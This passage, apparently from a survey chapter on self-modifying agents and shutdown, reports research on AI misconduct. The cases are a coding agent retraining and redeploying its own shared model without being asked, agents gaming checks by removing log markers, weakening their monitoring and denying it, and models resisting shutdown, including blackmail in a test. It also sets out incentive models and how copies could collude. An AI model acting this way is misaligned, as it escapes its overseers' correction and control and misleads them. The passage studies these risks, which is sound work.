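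*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related conflict in agents that modify themselves to perform better. An edit can improve current performance while changing what the agent can represent, how it updates or which further edits it accepts. Operators could keep sending corrections, but the agent would learn less and less from them. The operators in the machine room might mistake this for success for months, until they needed to change something.

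Corrigibility researchers look for goals that don't lead an agent to resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that these goals shouldn't reward the agent for deliberately changing its goal.

Even a realistic agent will sometimes accept a correction if refusing would leave it worse off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of Omohundro's argument, suggests that criminal AI systems might agree to add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid imprisonment. If the machine-room agent could choose only between the corrected function, worth 5 by its old measure, and a shutdown, worth 0, it would accept the correction. If it could prevent both the correction and the shutdown, it would keep the old function, worth 8.

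## What happens when current models can change their own weights or code?

The realistic agent of the previous section knows exactly which policy will result from each change it makes to itself. A language model that retrains itself doesn't know this, and neither do its designers. This hardly mattered for years, because engineers did most of the work of changing models. By late 2026, some models could do much of that work on themselves, and in one experiment a model did so without being asked.

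### A bug fix that replaced the model

Many organisations run open-weights models, which anyone can download, on their own servers. If an organisation uses one model for several jobs, its coding agent may have to maintain an application that runs on the same model as the agent. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes what a coding agent did in this situation.

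The application translated plain-language requests into queries in "kelp", a language the researchers had invented. For example, if a user wanted a new column with each row's rating minus 1.09, the correct output was `kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`. At first, the application got 0 percent of the test queries right.

The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent could edit the application's code, run tests, use training tools, change the model's weights and deploy a new model. It decided that the model it shared with the application was causing the problem, fine-tuned that model (trained it further on examples of the task) and replaced the original with the new version. From then on, the new model powered both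 the application and all future instances of the coding agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They completed the full update less reliably, so the experiment is stronger evidence that agents will consider retraining themselves than that they will usually succeed.

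Irregular demonstrated two side effects of self-modification. The updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. For instance, if an agent built its training examples from user logs that contained a password, deleting the logs would not remove the password from the weights. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, and a test of kelp queries would not have detected either change.

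Fine-tuning on a narrow task can erode earlier training by accident, which would be enough to explain the lost refusal, so these results don't show that the model acquired a new goal. The loss still matters for alignment because developers train refusals into a model on purpose. The agent's behaviour looks more like that of the ignorant agent, which treats its own weights as one more file, than that of the realistic agent, which would have considered how its successors would behave. But we can't infer from this one choice how the agent valued its options.

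It is harder to say whether the change was authorised. The researchers had given the agent the tools to train and deploy models, but had never asked it to replace this one. Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be legitimate but together produce lasting changes that nobody separately approved. For example, operators who asked the machine-room agent to correct its temperature forecasts might later find a different agent running the room.

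Agents have also changed the software that oversees them in settings other than such experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### A model that edits its weights without training

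Irregular's agent relied on ordinary training software to calculate the new weights. So did SEAL, an earlier system designed to let a model update its own weights (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models*). SEAL's model writes its own fine-tuning data and can choose settings for the update. Fine-tuning then changes the weights.

Other researchers have let models change more than their training data. The company doubleAI had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash modify itself by adding a "code layer", a small program inside the network that reads the network's internal states. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) reports that accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64 to 71 percent. In both projects, the researchers asked for the changes, and the reported gains are in ability.

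In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used no training. They gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters, access to their own weights. Many of the models' answers to mathematics problems ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, and the researchers asked the models to fix this visible failure.

A session begins with a report on how the model did on some practice problems. The model then works in turns, and on each turn it can do one of three things:

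- run Python code that reads and replaces weights
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
- read its hidden states, which are its activations at each layer

The model may run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The software blocks gradients and optimisers, so every new weight value has to come from a rule that the model wrote. It also rejects edits to the input and output layers, and edits that only rescale a whole block of weights, because these would act like changing how randomly the model picks its words. The instructions tell the model to leave its weights alone if no edit helps.

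To judge an edit, the model uses a paired test, in which the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem, the test works out how much the edit changed the share of correct answers. It then reports the average change over all $m$ problems, along with the standard error, which measures how uncertain that average is:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

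Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes, or how much they vary from problem to problem.

Suppose the model tests an edit on four problems, with two answers to each, and its accuracy on them changes by 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The average gain is 25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 32 points. An edit with no real benefit could produce a gain this large by chance, so the model would need to test it on more problems.

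The 27B model withdrew its edit in its first session, in which long answers made each test slow. Fan and colleagues then shortened the answers to allow more tests. The report at the start of the next session said that 80.5 percent of the model's answers had run out of space, but that 96 percent of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction in which they differed. Removing that direction from late layers made its answers worse, so it tried an earlier layer, layer 8. For each of the two matrices $W$ through which this layer writes its output, it made the change

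$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction it had found. This weakens whatever the matrix writes along $u$ by 5 percent and leaves the rest of its output alone. All three paired tests favoured the edit. On 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

A second design produced larger gains. The software checked each edit once on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy on the same 490 problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Fan and colleagues had chosen the final test in advance, so they could not have picked a favourable one afterwards.

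The best edit just adds 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer that uses linear attention, a way of combining information from earlier text that needs less computation than standard attention. Fewer answers then run out of space before they are finished. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times without answering, and the edited model solved it. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from finishing answers, and there is little sign that the model got better at mathematics.

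Smaller models did much worse on the same task:

| Model | What it did to its own weights | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit, as most of its code failed to run | Stayed at 9.0% |
| 4B | Added random noise, then withdrew its edits after the edited model solved nothing in its tests | Stayed at 41.0% |
| 9B | Added random noise and submitted an edit that its tests did not support | Fell from 47.5% to 0% |
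| 27B, best session | Changed one setting across many layers | Rose from 57.2% to 63.8% |

The 9B model had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong. The tests could therefore show that an edit brought no gain, but not how much accuracy the model would lose on problems it had been getting right.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The contrast in the table is less clear than it looks, because each smaller model's result comes from a single session with long answers. Under the same answer limit, the 27B model didn't find a useful edit either, though it withdrew the one it made.

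The model doing the editing runs on unchanged weights throughout a session. Its edits affect only the test runs it requests, so it is in effect operating on a copy of itself. Even the 9B model could still think as well as it did before it wrecked the copy. If each edit had immediately changed the model doing the editing, the first bad one might have destroyed its ability to notice and undo the damage.

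Every session also starts from the original weights. Accuracy rose with each edit the model submitted, but each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. Starting over prevents the slow decline that Tětek and colleagues describe, in which each slightly imperfect agent chooses its successor. But it also means the experiment hasn't shown the compounding gains from one edited model to the next that recursive self-improvement would require.

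Fan and colleagues authorised all of these edits and set the goal themselves. They measured changes in ability, and an accuracy score wouldn't show whether the model's goals or refusals had also changed.

### Repairing a damaged copy

In the same paper, Fan and colleagues also tested how a model would deal with damage to its weights. They took a copy of the 27B model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise about 200 times as large as the normal weights. The copy then solved none of 200 new mathematics problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupt, without saying which or how many, and never let it read the original values.

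The model first noticed that the copy's hidden states grew enormously from layer to layer, and guessed that the fault was near the start of the network. Edits based on this guess failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median weight. In layer 30, one weight was 1,397 times the median, while no other output matrix had a ratio above about 162. It then capped extreme weights at five times the median, but this was too strict and made more answers run out of space. A cap of 15 times the median worked.

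The repair raised the copy's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 0 to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the original model. But the model had also capped weights in 19 undamaged matrices. When Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0 percent. The model had identified the fault correctly, but its unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points.

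The repair also worked on tasks the model hadn't used to find it. Across six sets of problems with images, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, which is 83 percent of the original model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the edit corrected the fault and wasn't just tuned to mathematics problems.

The model that made the diagnosis was undamaged, so Fan and colleagues are generous in comparing it to a physician who falls ill and treats themself. A machine-room agent with the same damage would have to find it using its damaged weights, and the damaged copy solved none of the mathematics problems and few of the problems with images. An undamaged copy of the agent on another server could make the repair, but the operators could then simply copy its weights.

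How well the method works also depends on the kind of damage. A search for outliers would probably find a weight whose top exponent bit had flipped. The gradual drift that Ma and colleagues measured on faulty machines would be much harder to find, because it may leave no outliers.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

An agent can also change its behavior without changing its model's weights. An ordinary program, often called a scaffold, surrounds the model, supplies its instructions and tools, and controls how its output is used. A coding agent can edit this program as it would any other.

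In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests. The system picks a version of the agent from an archive, has it write a change to its own code, and runs the new version on programming tasks. Working versions join the archive, so a version with a mediocre score can still have successful descendants. Zhang and colleagues reported that performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

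Zhang and colleagues also reported that the system gamed one of its own checks. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't, and the researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims. A checking program used special markers in the agent's logs to detect them. One version of the agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This stopped the program from detecting the false claims, which were still there.

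Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering, because the agent interfered with the information that determined its score. A Gödel machine with a utility function for honest tool use would have had to prove that removing the markers made tool use more honest, and no such proof exists. Under testing, a change only has to raise the score. The agent's goals need not have changed for this to happen, since a search that keeps high-scoring versions will keep this one too, much as Layzell's search kept the radio. Zhang and colleagues had authorised the agent to rewrite itself but had forbidden this change.

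Hyperagents is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a single editable program with a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies both the task agent and itself. The system can therefore also improve how it makes improvements. According to *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), Hyperagents mostly rewrites the instructions for its two agents, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine writes new code, such as tools.

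Self-modification doesn't work with every model. In preliminary experiments for *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, three large open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken changes when they ran Hyperagents. All three are much larger than the 27B model that edited its own weights. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but model size alone doesn't determine whether self-modification succeeds.

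The same paper identifies a flaw in how researchers had set up some coding benchmarks, which could let an agent recover answers meant to be hidden. The developers of Hyperagents confirmed that their system had the flaw and accepted the proposed fix, though the older models in their experiments may never have exploited it. With an ordinary agent, such a flaw inflates one test result. A self-modifying agent may keep whatever raised its score, so a habit of looking for leaked answers could become part of its program and carry over to other work.

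An attacker could also introduce such a flaw on purpose. The paper's title alludes to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, could secretly insert a back door into later versions of itself. A poisoned benchmark might similarly contaminate a self-modifying agent. The people running the agent would have authorised it to improve itself, but they would not have authorised the attacker to influence what counted as an improvement.

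### Drift across several layers

An agent that runs for months can change its instructions, memories and weights at different times, and each change can affect the next. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a framework with five layers: pretraining, the later training that sets a model's default behaviour and refusals, a written self-description, memory, and changes to the weights after deployment. The self-description is a file that the agent reads at the start of each interaction and may be able to edit.

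For each layer $\ell$, Tallam estimates how quickly it changes ($\mu$), how strongly it affects later behaviour ($c$), how easily people can reverse a change ($r$) and how well they can observe it ($o$). These combine into a score for how hard the layer is to govern:

$$g_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell\, c_\ell\,(1-r_\ell)}{o_\ell + 0.05}$$

The 0.05 only keeps the score from becoming enormous when a layer is almost impossible to observe.

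| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on behaviour | Reversibility | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to the weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description changes fastest but gets the lowest score, because anyone can read it and restore an old version. Weights change less often but score higher, partly because they are hard to inspect. Tallam chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the ranking is a debatable assumption. The low reversibility assigned to weights seems especially questionable, because operators who keep the old weights file can restore the model exactly. Restoring it won't undo what the changed model did in the meantime, such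 as writing to its memory or training a successor.

Tallam predicts that self-modifying agents will mostly fail through gradual drift, in which each update looks reasonable but together they lead to behaviour that nobody authorised. Undoing a change also becomes less effective the longer people wait, because its effects spread to other layers. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem. If the machine-room agent rewrote its self-description to favour quick decisions, a month of hasty decisions would end up in its logs. The agent would still consult those logs after people restored the old description.

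Tallam tested this idea in a small experiment with GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's self-description originally called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and was then edited to call for quick, decisive ones. The agent then built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as deciding with incomplete information whether to install a security patch.

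With the original description and no memories, the answers scored 2.0 for decisiveness. With the edited description they scored 7.0, and after Tallam restored the original they scored 5.4. The share of the change that survived was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = 0.68$$

The agent's visible description was back to normal, but about two thirds of the change in its behaviour remained.

This shows that restoring one file may not restore an agent, but the cause is less clear. The memories recorded what users wanted, and an agent whose description had never been edited might have responded to them in the same way. Without testing such an agent, we can't separate the lasting effect of the edit from an ordinary response to user preferences. Five problems and one judging model are also too few for a precise estimate. Tallam made the edit deliberately and measured style, so the experiment doesn't show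 a change of goals or an agent exceeding its authority.

Irregular's results fit only part of Tallam's prediction. The agent's repair was locally reasonable and had effects that nobody authorised, as predicted, but those effects appeared without a long series of updates. The 9B model also collapsed suddenly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats weight updates as the way an agent could, in principle, alter its own values, and advises keeping them out of current production systems.

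A proper test of gradual drift would let an agent change its weights many times, with each version choosing the next change, and would measure the agent's refusals and choices as well as its accuracy. Researchers could probably run this test already on Fan and colleagues' model if they kept its weight changes from one session to the next.

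## Will an agent resist damage and shutdown?

An agent that knows its hardware can fail has a reason to protect it, even if nobody programmed the agent to value its own existence, because it can't pursue any goal once the hardware is destroyed. A deliberate shutdown also stops the agent from acting, so the agent has the same reason to resist it. Retraining is different because it may leave the agent pursuing other goals.

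### Why almost any goal favours survival

Suppose the machine-room agent earns utility $u$ at each step while it runs, and its hardware survives to the next step with probability $s$. Once it has failed, the state of the racks is worth $w$ per step by the agent's measure. With a discount rate of $\gamma$, the agent's expected total is

$$V = \frac{u + \gamma(1-s)\,\dfrac{w}{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma s}$$

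Let $u = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the racks overheat without the agent, so $w = 0$. With perfectly reliable hardware the total is 8. With a 5 percent risk of failure at each step, it is about 5.5. The agent would give up almost 2.5 units to remove that risk, whether the threat is a leaking pipe or an operator at the breaker. When $w$ is zero, removing the risk raises the total by 45 percent for any positive $u$, whatever the utility function measures, so a chess-playing agent would gain the same proportion.

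The result changes if a backup agent can do the job. If the backup earns 0.78 per step, the total under the same risk is 7.94, and removing the risk adds only 0.06. If the backup earns 0.9, the agent does best by going offline at once, for a total of 9. This kind of agent protects its own hardware only to the extent that nothing else would pursue its goal equally well, so it would resist replacement by an agent with a different goal much more than replacement by a copy.

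Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, some of which conflict with survival. If the machine-room agent also valued following its operators' orders, and lost 3 units by defying one, it would not defy an order to gain 2.5. Showing that survival helps with one goal is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do. That seems right, but safety then depends on the agent having the other goals and giving them enough weight.

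### How the answer depends on the agent

Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) studied agents that can rewrite their own code in an environment that can read the code but not change it. Such an agent can cause its own death by turning itself into something that no longer pursues its utility. In a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit, the agent can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*).

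An agent that maximises utility would accept an offer to delete its own control program if it expected more utility from doing so. For example, if the machine-room agent would get a utility of 1 per step forever after the deletion, accepting would be worth 10, compared with 8 for carrying on. An agent that wrongly believed in such an offer would also accept, and could not then repair its mistake. A "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise, would refuse any such offer.

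The pair's companion paper on the delusion box also lets the environment overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue informally that the threat affects their agents in different ways:

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it responds to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Keeping its original code | Avoids danger, and may stop exploring |
| Reward-maximising | The reward it observes | Can behave exactly like the survival agent once it controls its reward |
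| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy its goal | Finds a safe place to fake them, or pursues the goal in the real world |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its observations | Protects its code, but faking its observations hides threats from it |
| Knowledge-seeking | Learning about its environment | Protects its code in order to keep learning, and takes fewer risks |

The goal-seeking agent is the most worrying for people nearby. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

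The survival agent can also harm itself through caution. Suppose one action makes the environment delete the agent's code for a single step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even necessary for survival.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Thorstad lists their four requirements. A corrigible agent

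- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

The last two matter particularly for an embedded agent, because the shutdown button is a physical object that can break and the agent may design its own successor.

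The paper's goal is a utility function that makes an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button but, in MIRI's summary, gives the agent no incentive to prevent or cause the press. One approach combines two utility functions, one for normal work and one for shutting down, with the button as the switch between them. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself.

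Designers can make the agent indifferent to the switch by compensating it for being shut down. Suppose staying on is worth 8 to the machine-room agent, and being off is worth only the compensation $\theta$. If the agent leaves the button alone, the operators press it with probability 0.3. Obstructing them lowers this to 0.05, and the agent can also press the button itself. An option that leads to a press with probability $p$ is worth $8(1-p) + \theta p$.

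| Compensation $\theta$ | Leave the button alone | Obstruct the operators | Press the button | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 7.85 | 5 | Obstructs |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Any of the three |
| 10 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 10 | Shuts itself down |

Compensation works only while it exactly equals the value of staying on. If a quiet week lowered that value from 8 to 6 while the compensation stayed at 8, the agent would prefer shutdown.

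Even exact compensation doesn't make the agent corrigible. If the shutdown button's wire comes loose and fixing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, an agent that doesn't care whether the button works will leave the wire alone. It also has no reason to avoid accidentally breaking the button while doing something useful.

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the pattern in the table is general. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind the theorem, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by working backwards from later choices, and that it doesn't care about manipulating the button as such.

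Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes using the second case by giving the agent the goal of being shut down. If such an agent learned to escape human control, it would turn itself off, which would alert people to its abilities. The negative reward range that Martin and colleagues suggested for AIXI would act as a similar tripwire. Soares and colleagues had objected that a shutdown-seeking agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious. It could be serious in the machine room, where an agent without access to the breaker might overheat the racks until somebody cut the power.

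Thornley's own approach, which Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested in 2026, is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. An agent of this kind may prefer one ten-step future to another, but has no preference between ten steps and a hundred. Thorstad describes how the researchers measured this with

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l)$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability that the agent's behaviour leads to a history of length $l$. With two possible lengths, an agent that brings about each half the time scores 1, and one that always picks the longer scores 0. In small gridworlds where agents collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the game, training produced nearly perfect neutrality. The agents also collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

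Thorstad objects that a neutral agent can earn much less than an ordinary learner. Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long game allows ten. An ordinary learner takes the long game and gets ten, while a neutral agent chooses each game half the time and averages 5.5. Making the long game better doesn't change how often the neutral agent chooses it, so the loss can grow without limit. Neutrality could also leave an embedded agent exposed to accidents, because an accident shortens its history just as a shutdown does. A neutral machine-room agent might let the operators switch off the breaker, but it might also fail to move its server away from a leaking pipe.

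### What a request to shut down tells the agent

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that it ignores the effect of asking the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat foul things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. Likewise, an agent that prefers to stay on could still shut down when asked.

A shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the machine-room agent values staying on at 8 if all goes well and at −100 if there is a fire, and initially thinks the chance of a fire is 1 percent. Staying on is then worth 6.92, compared with 0 for shutting down. If an urgent request from the operators raises its estimate to 10 percent, staying on is worth −2.8, and the agent shuts down without compensation. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to ignoring a request, whatever the consequences.

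This works only if the agent's utility function includes the harm the operators are worried about. The agent whose designers forgot about water use would correctly conclude from a request to stop that the operators disliked the water bill, but it would still have no reason to comply. Thorstad accepts that the reply assumes some concern for people, but argues that failing to do exactly what people want is very different from ignoring their warnings about a catastrophe. This is a good point about catastrophes, but operators will more often want to turn an agent off for smaller reasons, and the agent could more easily be wrong about those.

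Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published another theorem in 2023, about agents in situations they never met in training. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the training situations. Suppose one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation. Swapping its reward for being off with its reward for some state the agent could keep returning to gives a function that favours staying on, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. Training is equally likely to produce either function, so the agent's reward function favours shutdown at most half the time, and less often if there are more such states.

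Thorstad rejects the assumption because it implies that a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about stealing an albino snake. Current models apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how a trained language model would respond to a shutdown.

### Tests on language models

The largest tests put shutdown in conflict with finishing a task. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut it down. A trial counted as resistance if the model still answered further problems.

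According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the user's message asked them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the message explained that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the message put shutdown above any other instruction.

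Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey an explicit instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer supplies, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because developers normally use the system prompt for rules that should take precedence. Some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite the instruction.

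Palisade Research, which ran these experiments, also tried a physical version. Its *Technical Report* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room containing a large red button that would shut the dog down. When the model saw on the dog's camera that a person had pressed the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Telling the model to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not end it. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

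### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

A model might resist because it values its own survival, or because it thinks the user most wants it to finish the maths. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to separate these explanations with its own version of the maths test. The team varied its prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes with each prompt.

| What the model was told | Episodes in which it complied immediately |
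|---|---|
| To finish the task, with no advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7 percent is not comparable with Schlatter and colleagues' figures because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early.

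The last two rows are the most informative. If Gemini valued its own survival, it should have resisted most when the team told it about the wipe, and as much after finishing its task as before. It did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, both with the clarified instructions and in the control experiment, over 500 samples each. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance notice, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 89 percent of cases.

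BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 percent of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with wording based on Google DeepMind's. If no cases occur in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. With no cases in 1,000 runs, that limit would be about 0.3 percent.

A reader of Google DeepMind's post replied that unclear instructions were the wrong explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown. The reader argued that obstructing a shutdown helps with almost any task, and that the models had followed this reasoning until a stronger instruction overrode it. Developers could add a line to the prompt for each case, the reader said, but could not foresee every case. A member of the team answered that a narrower version of this reasoning was enough to explain the results: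 a model resists because a shutdown would interrupt its current task. The team member said the results gave no evidence of a general tendency to stay alive, which training might or might not have produced.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. The narrow reasoning is the same calculation as in the formula for $V$, with the maths task as the goal, and it is enough to make an agent resist. The experiments are evidence against survival being an end in itself, at least in these models. But if the machine-room agent kept operators from the breaker because it was in the middle of a long cooling run, they would be in trouble whether or not it valued survival as an end in itself.

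Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The maths task involved no serious harm. It was a single task in a single study. Most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4. Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the models it tested. The objection about relying on a single task is weaker now that the robot dog has shown similar behaviour in a different task. In another test Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

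The first reason is the strongest. A model that interrupts a shutdown to finish some math problems may well stop doing so if somebody warns it of a disaster. These models all date from 2025, so the rates are also a poor guide to how their successors will behave.

### What would the model be preserving?

Self-preservation requires a self, and it is unclear what a language model's self is. *The Pando Problem* takes its name from a grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks and one root system. Each trunk can be felled without the others falling, so it is an individual in one sense, but the whole grove is also an individual in another sense because its trunks share roots and genes.

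The essay considers several candidates for the individual in an AI system: a single conversation, a model with all the conversations that run on its weights, a family of successive models under one name, or the character that training gives a model. One set of weights can support several characters, and developers could probably recreate a character fairly well by fine-tuning a different model.

Different events threaten different candidates:

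| Event | Conversation | Running program | Weights | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user leaves for good | Ends | Continues | Survive | Survives |
| The server loses power | Stops, but may resume from a saved log | Ends | Survive on disk | Survives |
| Operators replace the model with a retrained version | May resume from a log | Ends | Change | May change |
| Developers recreate the character in a new model and delete the old one | May resume from a log | Ends | Disappear | Mostly survives |

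The utility of Ring and Orseau's survival agent depends on keeping exactly its original code, so it would treat a harmless bug fix as its own death. The agent in the formula for $V$ doesn't need a definition of its own survival, because its utility depends only on what happens to the racks.

The experiments also differed in what they put at risk. Palisade's button would have stopped a robot and left the model's weights as they were. The warning in the maths test threatened the current session. Google DeepMind's replacement warning threatened the model itself, yet Gemini complied every time. The control experiment suggests that the models were protecting the unfinished task, which isn't among the candidates in the table.

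Researchers who ask which AI systems might deserve moral consideration face the same question. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats the trained Assistant character, not the underlying language model, as the candidate for moral consideration. The paper itself proposes a "functional self", which two systems can share while each remains a separate candidate. Two identical machine-room agents might therefore share one self, but shutting down both could still matter more than shutting down one.

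A model's view of what it is may depend on what people tell it. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Douglas and colleagues found in *The Artificial Self* (2026) that describing a model's identity in different ways can change its behaviour and its reports about itself. In a follow-up experiment, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, models given contradictory identities in their system prompts could consistently prefer to keep them, even when offered a coherent one. The effect was weaker but still present in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A developer, or a model that can edit its own self-description, might therefore be able to change what the model tries to protect by editing the description of its identity.

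The choice of unit also affects plans to have AI systems check each other. *The Pando Problem* suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is hard to make this a real fight, because the same brain controls both hands. If the operators used a second copy of the machine-room agent to report attempts to block the breaker, the two copies might reason so similarly that neither reported the other. This could happen without any communication between them, if each predicted that the other would stay silent and took this as a reason to do the same.

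### Could mortality make an agent care about others?

Most of the work above treats an agent's interest in survival as a danger. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that it could be a basis for alignment. They start from two conditions. The first is that the agent is embedded, so events can damage it. The second is that it drifts towards a terminal state unless it keeps working to prevent this, and it can't recover from that state by its own efforts.

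An agent in this position needs to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure its options by empowerment, the influence of its actions on what happens next. The usual formula is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\, S' \mid s)$$

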